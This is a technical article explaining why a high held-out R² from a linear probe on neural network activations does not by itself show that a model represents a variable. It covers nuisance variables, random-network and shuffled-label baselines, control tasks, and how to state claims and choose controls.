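# Linear probes and confounds: why a high R² does not show that a model represents a variable, and how to control for nuisance variables

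## What a linear probe measures and what its R² means

A neural network processes its input in layers, and each layer computes a list of numbers called activations. A linear probe is a linear regression or linear classifier that a researcher trains to predict some variable from these activations, without changing the network. Researchers have probed language models for the latitude of a city named in the prompt, networks trained on board games for the state of the board, and robot controllers for the position of the robot's wrist. When the probe predicts well, they often conclude that the network "represents" the variable.

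Showing that a model represents a variable takes more than a good prediction from a probe. The variable the probe predicts is called the target variable. A nuisance variable is another variable that is correlated with the target and could account for the probe's score by itself. If the target is a city's latitude, the city's country is an obvious candidate, because a network that encodes only the country gives a probe most of the information it needs to predict the latitude.

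### Fitting the probe

Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, describe a typical set-up. They passed the names of 39,585 places through Llama-2, a family of language models from Meta, and at every layer saved the activations for the last token of the name (a token is a word or a piece of one). In the largest model that makes 8,192 numbers per name per layer. Stacked up, they form a matrix $A$ with one row per place, and the latitudes and longitudes form a second matrix $Y$. The probe is a set of weights $W$ that maps one to the other, and ridge regression finds it:

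$$\hat W = \arg\min_W \|Y - AW\|^2 + \lambda \|W\|^2 = (A^\top A + \lambda I)^{-1} A^\top Y$$

The first term is the squared error on the training places. The second penalises large weights, and λ sets how heavily. At λ = 0 the method is ordinary least squares. Gurnee and Tegmark picked λ by leave-one-out cross-validation inside the training set. In principle, that means fitting the probe to all but one place, predicting the one left out, repeating this for every place, and keeping the λ with the smallest overall error. They then scored the probe on places not used in the fitting.

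With thousands of activations, the ridge penalty can determine whether the score is informative. Tipton (2026), in *Designing for Prediction*, shows that with $p$ predictors, $n$ examples, and no examples unusual enough to distort the fit, the predictors must truly account for roughly $(p+1)/n$ of the target's variance before least squares can be expected to beat a constant guess on new data. For 8,192 activations and all 39,585 places, that threshold is about 21 percent. If the activations truly explained 15 percent of a target's variance, plain least squares would make it look as if they did not predict the target at all. Ridge regression can do better. Tipton applied the formulas to a published study that predicted personality from 1,821 measures of smartphone behaviour in 624 people, and found that ridge could be expected to beat the sample mean but least squares could not.

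### Held-out R²

The usual score for a numerical target is R², which researchers should compute on examples that the fitting never touched:

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_i (y_i - \hat y_i)^2}{\sum_i (y_i - \bar y)^2}$$

Here $y_i$ is the true value for example $i$, $\hat y_i$ is the probe's prediction and $\bar y$ is the mean. The numerator is the probe's squared error, and the denominator is the squared error from always predicting the mean. *The out-of-sample R²* (Hawinkel, Waegeman and Maere, 2023) therefore defines the held-out score as a comparison of two predictors. A score of 1 means the probe predicts perfectly, and 0 means its squared error equals that of predicting the mean. The score is negative when the probe's error is larger, and it has no lower limit.

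R² can be negative on new data, which puzzles people who learned it as "the share of variance explained". On the data used for fitting, least squares with an intercept can't do worse than predicting the mean, because it could always set every weight to zero and leave only the intercept. On new data, it can do worse. Suppose the targets vary around zero and each prediction is exactly twice its target. Each error is then as large as the target, and R² is 0. If each prediction is three times its target, R² is −3. The correlation between predictions and targets is 1 in both cases, so squared correlation can't replace held-out R², although the two are equal for ordinary least squares on its own training data.

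Large negative R² values occur in real studies. In *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026) trained probes on pictures in one drawing style and tested them on the same kinds of scene in another. R² fell as low as −58.8. After they rescaled the probe's output to suit the new style, R² was 0.16 in one direction of transfer and 0.31 in the other. *Near-Zero Forgetting Is Not Enough* (2026), a study of robot-control networks that fits its probes without a penalty, records large negative scores as −1.

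An R² score depends on which mean is used as the baseline and on how spread out the target is. scikit-learn's *sklearn.metrics.r2_score*, a standard Python function, uses the mean of the test targets, whereas Hawinkel and colleagues use the mean of the training data. The difference is negligible with a random split, but it can be large when the test set is a single held-out country, whose average latitude may be far from the world's. The effect of spread can be seen in Gurnee and Tegmark's results for Llama-2's largest model, where R² is 0.911 for places around the world and 0.359 for places in New York City. They had expected a low score for the city because many of its places are obscure. That is probably part of the reason, but the city is also so small that a probe that misses by ten kilometres is close to useless there, even though the same error would be tiny on a world map.

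When a probe predicts categories, accuracy or AUROC takes the place of R². Accuracy is the share of test examples that the probe labels correctly. AUROC is the probability that the probe gives a randomly chosen positive example a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one, so guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect probe gets 1. Accuracy has no built-in baseline. If 90 percent of the statements in a test set are true, a classifier that labels every statement true has an accuracy of 0.90 but an AUROC of 0.5.

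### A score of 0.90 from the wrong variable

Testing on held-out data guards against a probe that has memorised its training examples, but it does not control for nuisance variables. A short calculation shows how serious this problem can be.

Let $T$ be the target and $N$ a nuisance variable, both scaled to mean 0 and variance 1, with correlation $\rho$ between them. Suppose the network encodes $N$ exactly and holds nothing else about $T$. The best linear prediction of $T$ is then $\rho N$, and its expected squared error is

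$$E(T - \rho N)^2 = 1 - 2\rho^2 + \rho^2 = 1 - \rho^2,$$

so that R² = ρ². With a correlation of 0.95 the probe reaches 0.9025. In effect it finds the direction in the activations that carries $N$, multiplies by 0.95, and reports the result as $T$. More data will not expose it, because the test examples have the same correlation as the training examples. A network that encoded $T$ itself, with noise making up a tenth of the signal's variance, would give about the same score.

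A high score can also come from a nuisance variable that is encoded imperfectly, or from several nuisance variables together. If the probe can recover only 90 percent of $N$'s variance, and $N$ is linearly related to $T$, the score for $T$ is still 0.9025 × 0.9, or about 0.81. Two uncorrelated nuisance variables that each have a correlation of only 0.67 with the target together give a score of 0.90. Checking that no single variable correlates closely with the target therefore does little to rule out confounding.

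Gurnee and Tegmark describe how this problem could affect their own result. Suppose a language model has a separate feature for membership of each country but doesn't represent where the countries are. A linear probe can give each feature weights equal to that country's latitude and longitude, which places every city at the centre of its country. The resulting map looks good, but the model supplied only each city's country, and the coordinates came from the labels used to train the probe.

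### Four claims inside one word

"The network represents latitude" can mean at least four things, and they need different evidence.

The weakest claim is that latitude is decodable, meaning that a linear map can recover it from the activations at this layer, on inputs like the test inputs. A high held-out R² by itself supports this claim but none of the others. A low score supports even less. *Excess Separability* (2026) describes the consensus that a failed linear probe shows only that the property is not linearly decodable at the chosen point in the network. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) also distinguishes between information being present and being linearly decodable.

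A stronger claim is that the activations predict latitude beyond what named nuisance variables, such as country, already predict. Garg (2026) argues in *How High Is 0.6?* that a raw score has no fixed meaning until it is compared with a floor, the score that the nuisance variables reach without the activations. An R² of 0.6 is well above a floor of 0.1 but no higher than a floor of 0.6. Most researchers seem to want to make this stronger claim, but the ρ² calculation shows why an R² alone cannot support it.

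A high R² also does not show that the variable accounts for much of the variance in the activations. Kutluozen and colleagues tested this by running the regression backwards, from the variables to the activations. They used DINOv3, a vision network trained on images without labels, and showed it drawn scenes in which they knew the position of every person and animal. A linear probe recovered the twelve position coordinates with an average R² of 0.88, but the same coordinates explained 0.18 of the variance in the activations. Twelve variables could not have explained all of that variance. In one of the two drawing styles, any twelve directions could carry at most 0.61 of it, and the positions explained about a third of that maximum. The two measures can also move in opposite directions. From the smallest to the largest DINOv3 model they tested, the probe's average R² rose from 0.855 to 0.914,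 while the share of activation variance that the positions explained fell from 0.257 to 0.169.

The last claim is that the network uses the variable to compute its output. Gurnee and Tegmark state explicitly that a variable can be decodable without being used. Testing for use directly requires an intervention, in which a researcher changes the activations and observes the output. The network doesn't necessarily use a direction that carries a large share of the variance, and it may well depend on one that carries very little.

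### What counts as a world model

The same ambiguity affects the debate over whether networks have "world models", meaning internal encodings of the state of the environment that produced their inputs. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025) propose a definition in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn*. Under their definition, a network's activations contain a world model if a simple function of the activations, typically a linear probe, yields the same thing as a simple description of the world. This is little more than decodability and, as they point out, it includes trivial cases, so they add conditions. A world model is "learned" only if no equally simple function of the raw input would do as well, "emergent" only if no simple function of the output would, and "causal" if it determines some aspect of the network's output.

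These conditions are hard to meet. Li and colleagues note that statistics on which words occur near each other already contain a rough linear map of geography. They conclude that more work is needed to show that the maps in Gurnee and Tegmark's study are learned in their sense.

Other researchers define a world model differently. Kutluozen and colleagues reserve "linear world model" for a network in which the chosen variables account for most of the activations' variance, a condition that Li and colleagues do not impose. DINOv3 has an R² of 0.88 when the activations predict the variables and 0.18 when the variables predict the activations, so it could plausibly meet Li and colleagues' basic definition but fails Kutluozen and colleagues' definition. In reinforcement learning, a world model usually also has to capture the effects of actions, which Li and colleagues leave for later work. Some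 authors judge by behaviour alone, which Li and colleagues reject because a lookup table could predict every position in tic-tac-toe without modelling the game. A higher R² would not settle these disagreements, so a paper that claims a world model has to state which definition it uses.

### History, and the steps of a controlled study

Researchers were training classifiers on word embeddings (fixed lists of numbers that stand for words) by 2015. The name "probe" comes from *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (Alain and Bengio, 2016), which compared its classifiers to thermometers placed at many points in a network. In ResNet-50, an image classifier, the probes' error fell from 0.99 at the input to 0.31 near the output. The probes predicted the same classes that the network was trained to output, and they tested how easily a linear classifier could separate those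 classes at each depth, so nuisance variables were hardly a concern. They became a pressing concern once other researchers used probes to study grammar, meaning and facts about the world.

Researchers raised doubts about probing between 2018 and 2022, and Belinkov (2021) reviews most of them in *Probing Classifiers*. Several groups found that probes could decode a good deal even from networks with random weights. In 2019 Hewitt and Liang gave words random labels and showed that an expressive probe could learn those too, so its accuracy might reflect the probe more than the network. In 2021 Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy trained networks on data in which a property was useless for the task, and found that probes could still predict the property from the networks. In 2022 Kumar, Tan and Sharma called probing classifiers unreliable for detecting concepts. Some papers still treat a probe's R²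 as a measure of how much information about the target a representation contains, including *Near-Zero Forgetting Is Not Enough*, from November 2026.

A controlled study follows roughly these steps. Before looking at any probe score, researchers state the claim, list the nuisance variables and split the data. They fit the same probe to an untrained copy of the network. They score a predictor that uses only the nuisance variables, then add the activations and record how much held-out R² rises. Subtracting the nuisance variable from the activations instead can mislead. If the target and nuisance variable are too closely tied to separate, researchers collect data in which the two vary more independently. They also compare the probe with the network's own output, and if the claim is that the network uses the variable, they intervene to test it. Belinkov does not call for every control in every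 study, and which ones matter depends on the claim.

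## Checking whether the score needs a trained network

A linear probe can score well on an untrained network. Kutluozen and colleagues fitted a probe to a ResNet-50 with random weights and recovered the positions of the people and animals in their drawn scenes with an average R² of 0.95, compared with 0.93 for the trained ResNet-50. They leave the untrained network out of their main counts because its normalisation layers keep arbitrary default settings without training data. But there is a general reason to expect such scores from wide networks.

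### Why a wide random network decodes smooth variables

Suppose a layer has $d$ units with random weights, and write $\psi_\omega(x)$ for the output of a unit with weights $\omega$ on input $x$. Imagine first an infinitely wide layer that contains every possible unit. If a target $z$ varies smoothly with the input (in a technical sense that depends on the kind of unit), some weighted average over all the units reproduces it exactly:

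$$z(x) = E_\omega[\beta(\omega)\,\psi_\omega(x)]$$

Here $\beta(\omega)$ is the weight on each unit. A real layer has only $d$ units, but they are a random sample from the infinite collection. A probe that gives each of them the weight $\beta(\omega)/d$ computes a sample average, which approaches the true average as the sample grows, much as a poll does. If no unit's output is larger than $K$, and the mean square of the weights is at most $B^2$, then the expected squared error obeys

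$$E(\hat z(x) - z(x))^2 \le \frac{K^2 B^2}{d}.$$

The argument for this bound doesn't assume any training, and doubling the width halves the bound. The constant $B$ is small for a target variable that changes gradually with the input. For one that flips back and forth with tiny changes in the input, $B$ is so large that no realistic width would be enough.

The proof shows that good probe weights exist, but ridge regression on a few thousand labelled examples may still fail to find them. The bound is also too loose to determine how wide the network must be. Kutluozen and colleagues used a simulation to find out.

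One experiment used random points in a square, with the two coordinates as the target variables. Each point went through 256 fixed random cosine functions and then into a small two-layer network. One version of the network kept its random weights. Two others were trained to output the coordinates, one of them with weight decay, a penalty that keeps the weights small. In the random network, the probe's R² reached about 1 once the probed layer had roughly 100 units. At that width and above, the score could not distinguish the random network from the trained ones.

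### Predicting the activations from the variables

At a width of 1,024, the ordinary forward R² was 1.000 in all three networks. Reversing the regression to predict the activations from the coordinates, as in the DINOv3 test, did distinguish them. The reverse R² was 0.99 in the network trained with weight decay, 0.78 in the one trained without it, and about 0.2 in the random one.

A probe can predict the coordinates perfectly even when they explain little of the variance in the activations. Suppose two activations copy the two coordinates, and eight others with the same variance are unrelated to them. A probe can ignore those eight and reach an R² of 1, but the coordinates explain only 20% of the total variance. A random network produces a lot of this extra variation. Weight decay probably reduces it, because reading a variable from a low-variance direction requires large output weights,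 which weight decay penalizes.

Kutluozen and colleagues pair reverse R² with two more diagnostics. The first, spectral concentration, measures whether the variables line up with the directions in which the activations vary most. They take as many of the strongest principal components as there are independent variables, rescale each to the same variance, and average the share of each that the variables predict. The second, transfer, tests a probe under a different condition from the one it was fitted under. In the simulation, they fitted the probe on points near the centre of the square and tested it on points further out. The random network still reached 0.89 at a width of 1,024, so transfer is the weakest of the three at exposing a wide random network.

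They then compared six pretrained vision transformers with randomly initialised copies, again using the twelve position coordinates in the drawn scenes. The ranges across the six were:

| Measure | Pretrained | Random weights |
|---|---|---|
| Forward R² | 0.86 to 0.91 | 0.45 to 0.74 |
| Reverse R² | 0.17 to 0.26 | 0.02 to 0.03 |
| Spectral concentration | 0.21 to 0.27 | 0.02 to 0.04 |
| Correlation between prediction and target in a new drawing style | 0.26 to 0.48 | 0.02 to 0.31 |

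Training makes a moderate difference to the forward score and roughly a tenfold difference to reverse R². The result held on photographs of faces with 40 labelled attributes. The attributes reached 0.28 to 0.36 of their largest possible share in the pretrained networks, and 0.07 to 0.11 in the random ones.

These comparisons are less impressive when the raw images are included as a baseline. Linear regression on the pixels, with the images shrunk to 32 by 32, recovered the positions with an R² of 0.995, higher than for any of the networks. Reverse R² for the pixels was 0.17, about the same as for the lower-scoring pretrained transformers. On this evidence, the positions fail Li and colleagues' condition for a "learned" world model. Regression on the raw input takes little compute, and probing studies that can run it should report the result.

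A high reverse R² does not show that a network has learned anything either. On 3D Shapes, a set of simple renderings of single objects, forward R² for the vision network DINOv3 was 0.96 with or without training, while reverse R² was 0.67 with random weights and 0.11 after training. The object's size and colours account for much of the variation in these pictures, so a random network whose activations stay close to the input gets a high reverse R².

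Low scores are also easy to misread, because all the measures are linear. A network that encodes a compass direction $\theta$ as $\cos\theta$ and $\sin\theta$, and encodes nothing else, represents the direction perfectly, along a circle. But if $\theta$ is spread evenly between −180 and 180 degrees, a linear function of $\theta$ predicts only $3/\pi^2$, or about 0.30, of the variance in the activations, and a forward probe for $\theta$ reaches an R² of only 0.61. Both scores would be 1 if the researcher had coded the direction by its sine and cosine. In two of six comparisons on standard image sets, Kutluozen and colleagues found that recoding the variables changed whether the pretrained or the random network had the higher reverse R². A low score does show that the chosen variables, as coded, do not linearly account for most of the variance, but the network may still encode them along a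 curve or in directions of low variance.

### Activations hold no more than the input

Pixels can beat the network because a network computes its activations from its input, and computation can't add information about the outside world. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, turned this into an objection to probing as a whole. Write $I(T;S)$ for the mutual information between a target $T$ and the input $S$, which measures how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. If $A$ stands for the activations, the data-processing inequality gives

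$$I(T;A) \le I(T;S).$$

If different inputs always produce different activations, someone could in principle recover the input from the activations, so the activations contain as much information as the input. Pimentel and colleagues argue that this is a mild assumption for BERT, an early language model, because two long lists of real numbers are extremely unlikely to match exactly. The same reasoning covers most networks with random weights. The question of how much information about grammar a network's activations contain is therefore trivial, because they contain as much as the sentence does. For the same reason, an R² can't measure the amount of information in a layer.

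Training can change how easily a probe extracts the information. Pimentel and colleagues accepted this and called for a proper definition of "ease of extraction", but did not attempt one themselves. They recommended always using the most accurate probe available, however complex, because it gives the best estimate of mutual information. That makes sense if the goal is to estimate mutual information, but a powerful probe can hide what training did to a network.

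Their experiments compared BERT with fastText, a set of word vectors that ignore context. BERT gave more information than fastText about parts of speech in only five of eleven languages, and the gain was never more than 9 percent of the total uncertainty about the tag. For grammatical relations between words, the gain was at most 12 percent. The idea of subtracting what a simpler source already predicts was later developed into conditional probing.

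### Control tasks

In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) asked how much of a probe's accuracy comes from the probe itself rather than the representation. Their real task was to predict each word's part of speech, with 45 possible tags. For the control task, they assigned each word in the vocabulary a random tag and used that tag wherever the word occurred. The random tags are unrelated to grammar, so a probe can predict them only by recognising each word and memorising its tag. Hewitt and Liang defined selectivity as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task.

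On the first layer of ELMo, another early language model, a linear probe had 97.2 percent accuracy on the real tags and 71.2 percent on the random ones, a selectivity of 26.0. A probe with one hidden layer of 1,000 units had 97.3 percent accuracy on the real tags and 92.8 percent on the random ones, a selectivity of only 4.5. Most of the second probe's accuracy could have come from memorising words. This is a good reason to use linear probes, or nonlinear ones with very small hidden layers, and it probably did a lot to make them the usual choice.

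Hewitt and Liang found that a linear probe was about as accurate on an untrained network as on ELMo, but less selective. Accuracy was 96.6 percent on ELMo's second layer and 96.3 percent on an untrained network that received the same word vectors, while selectivity was 31.4 for ELMo and 20.6 for the untrained network. Their explanation is that word identity is easier to read from the untrained network, and the probe gets its accuracy there by memorising. Accuracy alone would have suggested that training added almost nothing.

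Pimentel and colleagues soon objected that the ideal solution to a control task is a lookup table, and saw no reason to penalise memorisation when people have to memorise words too. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested the assumption that only the probe can learn a control task. If that were true, control accuracy would not depend on the network, but it fell substantially when the probes were applied to a random network instead of a trained one. Selectivity therefore depends on both the probe and the activations.

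Control tasks are still widely used. The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (November 2026) overstates what they show when it presents high selectivity as an indication that the representation "genuinely encodes the target property". In a study of city latitudes where each city occurs once, a probe can't memorise anything about the held-out cities, so the control score is near zero. Selectivity then nearly equals the raw score, even if the network encodes only each city's country.

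### Fitting the same probe to a random network

The most direct check on whether a score needs training is the random-network baseline. Jain and Wu (2026), in *RIGIDBENCH*, give a clear example. They used simulated clips of falling, rolling and colliding objects, and probed Wan 2.2, an open video generator, for each object's position in space. They fitted separate probes at 30 layers and five levels of noise, and repeated everything on a copy with random weights and on a copy that they had trained further on such clips. These are the average held-out R² values for position:

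| Network | Linear probe | Linear probe, shuffled labels | Nonlinear probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random weights | 0.388 | −0.007 | 0.769 |
| Wan 2.2 | 0.709 | −0.006 | 0.878 |
| Wan 2.2, trained further | 0.785 | −0.008 | 0.924 |

The random network scores well above zero because it is only partly random. Jain and Wu kept the component that compresses the video before it reaches the network, as well as the layout of the patches, and both carry spatial structure. Training accounts for 0.321 of the linear probe's score of 0.709, but only 0.109 of the nonlinear probe's 0.878, because a nonlinear probe can extract some of the information that a linear probe can read only after the network is trained. Attributing either full score to training would therefore overstate its effect, especially for the nonlinear probe.

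A poorly tuned baseline can also make training look more beneficial than it is. Kutluozen and colleagues first used the same fixed ridge penalty for pretrained and randomly initialised DINOv3, and the random network scored 0.33. Choosing the penalty by cross-validation raised its score to 0.66, while the pretrained network's score rose only from 0.88 to 0.91. In their experiments, random activations had 14 to 29 times less total variance than trained ones, so a fixed penalty constrained the probes on random activations far more. Each network needs its own penalty, and it is worth averaging the baseline score over several random initialisations.

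Researchers must also decide which weights to randomise. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) shows that a probe can predict the sentiment of film reviews with some success from a fully randomised BERT. It also lists alternatives to full randomisation, such as resetting only some blocks of layers or using a partly trained checkpoint. For language models, the main choice is whether to keep the trained embeddings, the vectors that represent tokens as they enter the network. Keeping them tests whether the layers above add anything to what the embeddings already contain. This matters for a target like latitude, because word statistics contain rough information about where places are. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) tested randomised models both with and without the trained embeddings. It drew new weights with the same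 mean and variance as the trained ones, which is sensible when the scale of the weights could affect the score.

Scores stay above chance even with random embeddings. *The Signs Were Always There* (2026) searched for meaningful features in three language models and found scores of 0.60 to 0.68 with random weights and 0.76 to 0.84 with trained weights, where chance is 0.5. Similarities between the input vectors pass through the random layers. *Emergent Semantic Role Understanding in Language Models* (2026) uses a more demanding baseline, which leaves the middle of the network random but trains its embeddings and output layer on the task.

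If a probe scores higher on the trained network than on a random one, that is evidence that training made the target easier to decode, but it doesn't rule out a nuisance variable. For example, a latitude probe will score higher on a language model that has learned which country each city belongs to than on a random network, even if the model has learned nothing else about location.

### Retraining the network on shuffled data

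Training teaches a network many things, including how common each token is and which tokens occur together. To find out which of these a probe's score depends on, a researcher can train a second copy of the network on data that lacks one kind of structure.

Suppose we train a network on taxi routes, each a sequence of street corners, and probe it for position on the map. Shuffling the corners within each route destroys their order, but corners from the same part of town still occur together. Shuffling corners across the whole data set removes that grouping too. If the probe reaches an R² of 0.80 on the original network and 0.75 on one trained with the within-route shuffle, the original network could have learned most of its map from which corners share a route, without learning how the streets connect. Comparing it with a random network could not have shown this, because a random network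 has learned neither.

Retraining takes too much compute for most large language models, though it is feasible for small networks. The copy trained on shuffled data may also learn less overall, because its data contain less to learn, so the researcher should check how well it predicts held-out data shuffled in the same way.

### Shuffled labels, and why they miss a confound

Shuffling the labels takes less work because the network stays the same. The researcher randomly reassigns the target values among the examples, refits the probe, and compares the scores. This detects some coding errors as well as probes that fit noise. For example, in Gurnee and Tegmark's set-up, ordinary least squares would reach an R² of about 0.21 on shuffled latitudes if someone mistakenly scored it on its training data.

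The error with shuffled targets is also a convenient unit for a probe's errors. *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models* (Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider, 2026) probed networks that learn to predict simple physical systems, and reported each error as a percentage of this baseline. Errors were mostly between 0 and 7 percent for positions and between 3 and 22 percent for velocities. A small percentage means only that the probe does much better than chance. In one of the paper's simulations, probes kept an R² of 1 while noise in the model's predictions made the model fail at its task.

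Shuffled labels can't expose a confound. In the earlier example, a network encodes only a nuisance variable $N$, but a probe for the target $T$ still scores about 0.90. Shuffling $T$ breaks its link to both the activations and $N$, so the probe can no longer use $N$ and its score falls to about zero. If the network had encoded $T$ itself, the scores would also be about 0.90 and zero. The control is so easy to pass that even the random video network in Jain and Wu's table does, scoring 0.388 on the real labels and −0.007 on the shuffled ones.

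A better shuffle keeps the link between the labels and the nuisance variable. For city latitudes, the researcher would shuffle the latitudes only among cities in the same country. Every country then keeps its average latitude, so a probe that uses only country information scores as well on the shuffled labels as on the real ones. A probe does better on the real labels only if it also uses information about location within countries.

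*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) applies this idea to probes that predict success or failure from activations at different positions in a model's reasoning. Success rates differ between positions, so a probe could score well by detecting the position. One control, following Hewitt and Liang, gives each position a single random label. Another shuffles the real labels only within a position, which preserves each position's success rate. All 50 main probes scored higher than the within-position control, by an average AUROC of 0.284 in one language model and 0.263 in another, so position can't fully explain their scores.

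*Refit the Probe* (2026) gets a similar effect by moving whole label sequences from one input to another, which keeps each label at its original position. On a bracket-matching task, the control probes scored 0.24, the score expected from position alone, and the real probes scored 1.00.

Shuffling within groups works only for nuisance variables that the researcher has thought of and recorded. Each group also needs several members, since shuffling within a country that has one city changes nothing. The researcher has to cut a continuous nuisance variable, such as distance from the coast, into bins. If the bins are wide, the variable still varies within each one, and the shuffle breaks that part of its link to the target. The control score is then too low, which makes the real probe look better than it is.

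## Stating the claim, listing the nuisance variables and splitting the data

Researchers who state the claim, list the nuisance variables or split the data after seeing the probe's scores can easily end up with the answer they hoped for.

### Writing the claim as a contrast

Garg recommends stating a claim in terms of the target $T$, the full input $I$ that the network receives, and restricted information $O$, which is a part or summary of $I$. The claim is that the activations predict $T$ beyond what $O$ predicts. Researchers choose $O$ so that the claim would be uninteresting if $O$ were enough. For city latitudes, $T$ is the latitude, $I$ is the city's name, and $O$ could be the city's country.

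Garg's own experiment shows how specific this can get. Garg trained small transformers to combine the results of several studies of one effect. Study $i$ reports an estimate and its sampling variance $\sigma_i^2$. The true effects also differ between studies, with a variance $\tau^2$ that the network never sees. The best weight for study $i$ is $1/(\sigma_i^2+\tau^2)$, and the target is the logarithm of the total weight:

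$$T = \log \sum_i \frac{1}{\sigma_i^2 + \tau^2}$$

The input contains the estimates and the sampling variances. Garg sets $O$ to the sampling variances alone, because a network could use them to predict some of $T$ without computing $\tau^2$. If the activations predict $T$ better than the variances do, this is evidence that the network computed something about $\tau^2$ from how much the estimates differ.

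Often no single choice of $O$ is clearly right, and in that case Garg recommends reporting results for a nested sequence of choices. For latitude, these might be the continent, then the country, then the country and province. If the activations improve a prediction made from the country but not one made from the country and province, the network's map is probably no finer than provinces. The sequence has to stop before $O$ identifies the city, because the city fixes the latitude and leaves nothing for the activations to add.

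### Kinds of nuisance variable

Nuisance variables come in several kinds, and for each kind researchers can build a predictor that doesn't use the activations.

| Kind | Examples | A predictor without activations |
|---|---|---|
| Location and time | Coordinates, country, year, position in an episode | Regression on coordinates or dates |
| Local summaries of the input | Average colour or texture of an image patch, the last few moves | Regression on those summaries |
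| Wording, format and length | Negation, keywords, number of answer options | Classifier on word counts |
| Item difficulty | Length of a proof, number of steps | Classifier on features of the question |
| The network's output | Its answer, its confidence | Regression on the output |

Location belongs on the list of nuisance variables even if the network never receives coordinates. In *Recoverable Geographic Location Information in Earth-Observation Embeddings*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026) probed AlphaEarth and Tessera, two networks that turn a year of satellite data about a patch of ground into 64 or 128 numbers. They used 284 European solar farms so that every patch showed the same kind of object. Ridge regression located held-out farms with a mean error of 180 km from AlphaEarth, 236 to 257 km from two versions of Tessera, and 381 to 392 km from raw satellite readings. Random guesses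 missed by 1,350 km, but that baseline is weak. Since 231 of the farms are in Spain, always guessing the middle of Spain would do much better. The researchers don't claim that the networks encode coordinates explicitly, and the probes may have relied on patterns specific to a country. Location is still a nuisance variable in that case, because a probe that can recover a patch's rough location can also predict anything that varies smoothly across the map.

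Rodriguez-Pardo and Tavoni (2026), in *A harmonised dataset for Earth system foundation models*, measured how well location alone predicts other variables. Their dataset, WorldTensor, puts hundreds of environmental and economic variables on one global grid. Raw latitude and longitude would make a poor baseline because a linear model can fit only a planar trend to them, as Gursoy (2026) points out in *CartoVec*. Rodriguez-Pardo and Tavoni instead turned the coordinates into 130 sine and cosine features. Ridge regression on these features reached a mean test R² of 0.34 over 26 variables. Fourteen climate and terrain predictors reached 0.41 on the same 26 variables.

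They also tried a local summary. Random, untrained filters computed features from a small patch of seven maps around each point, and ridge regression on these features reached a mean R² of 0.63. That mean covers only 19 variables, because the other seven served as inputs, so it isn't directly comparable with 0.34. The scores for individual variables are comparable:

| Variable | Coordinates | Random features of the local patch |
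|---|---|---|
| Vegetation index | 0.53 | 0.97 |
| Nitrogen dioxide | 0.23 | 0.84 |
| Power plant capacity | 0.01 | 0.58 |

Suppose a trained network that receives the same patches predicts nitrogen dioxide with an R² of 0.80. That is higher than the 0.23 from the coordinates but lower than the R² from random features of the patch. A researcher who lists only location as a nuisance variable would miss the second comparison.

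Time can also be a confound. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) describes how a probe meant to predict whether a language model will answer correctly can end up detecting dates instead. If the test set mixes easy questions about older events with questions about events after the model's training data ended, "correct" and "before the cutoff" are nearly the same label, and a probe can score well by detecting that a question mentions 2025. The paper adds obscure older questions that the model gets wrong, and compares the probe with a classifier that uses only the question's year, subject, length and keywords.

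When wording is the nuisance variable, the baseline should be the best text classifier available, since word counts may miss patterns that a better classifier finds. *Structured but Silent* (2026) used probes on language models to detect which capabilities a request calls for, and tested them on 220 requests with deliberately misleading wording. Probes on Llama 3.1 8B were 79.1 percent accurate on the feature the wording was meant to disguise. Two text classifiers, one using short word sequences and the other sentence embeddings from a separate network, reached about 62 percent.

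A probe with a perfect AUROC can still depend on a wording nuisance. *Decodability Is Not Validity* (Klein, 2026) gives the example of a probe that scores whether a restaurant review praises the service. Let $T$ be 1 if it does and 0 if not, let $N$ be the same for the food, and suppose the probe computes $T + 0.5N$. Every review that praises the service scores at least 1, and every other review scores at most 0.5, so AUROC is 1. But rewriting only the sentence about the food to add or remove praise changes the score by 0.5.

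Item difficulty is a nuisance variable for any probe that predicts success. *It's the Problem, Not the Path* (2026) reviews studies that predict from activations whether a model's reasoning will reach the right answer, some with an AUROC above 0.9, and finds that few control for how hard the problem is. Difficulty can also be decoded from activations. In *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026), the measured advantage of activations depends on the baseline. Adding activations from early in the answer to a few surface features of the text raised AUROC by 0.243, but the activations' advantage over a classifier that used the words of the prompt and the answer so far was 0.118. On a second set of questions, built to test difficulty, features of the question predicted success about as well as the activations did. Some signal remained in comparisons between two answers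 to the same question, which hold difficulty constant.

The network's output belongs on the list because a probe may predict the target only by recovering what the network is about to say.

### How the nuisance variable relates to the target

Adding more controls isn't always better. *A Multiverse of Good and Bad Controls* (2026) describes the view from causal inference that the question and the causal structure largely determine which controls belong in a regression. Probing measures prediction, so rules for estimating causal effects don't automatically apply to it. Still, diagramming the causal relation between the target and each nuisance variable shows what controlling for that variable would test.

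In the first diagram, the nuisance variable is a common cause of the target and of something else in the input:

$$\text{words in the question} \leftarrow \textbf{year} \rightarrow \text{correct answer}$$

A network that encodes only the words can appear to represent correctness. Controlling for the year tests whether activations distinguish right from wrong answers to questions about the same period, which is usually what researchers want to know. But if they claim that the model recognises when a question lies beyond its training data, the date is part of what they are looking for, and controlling for it removes some of the evidence.

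Sometimes the nuisance variable is an ingredient of the target, as in Garg's experiment:

$$\textbf{sampling variances} \rightarrow \text{total weight} \leftarrow \text{variance between studies}$$

If a variable depends on several inputs, controlling for one of them tests whether the network also computes the rest. For example, the state of an Othello board depends on who placed each disc and which discs later moves flipped. Controlling for who placed each disc when probing for the board state tests whether the network represents the flips.

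This can understate what a network computes. Suppose $T = N + Z$, where $N$ and $Z$ are independent and $N$ supplies 90 percent of the variance in $T$. A network that computes $T$ perfectly can add at most 0.10 to the R² that $N$ reaches alone. Reporting that the activations "add only 0.10" would be badly misleading, because that is the most they could add. If $N$ determines $T$ completely, controlling for $N$ leaves no variance in $T$ to explain, whatever the network computes.

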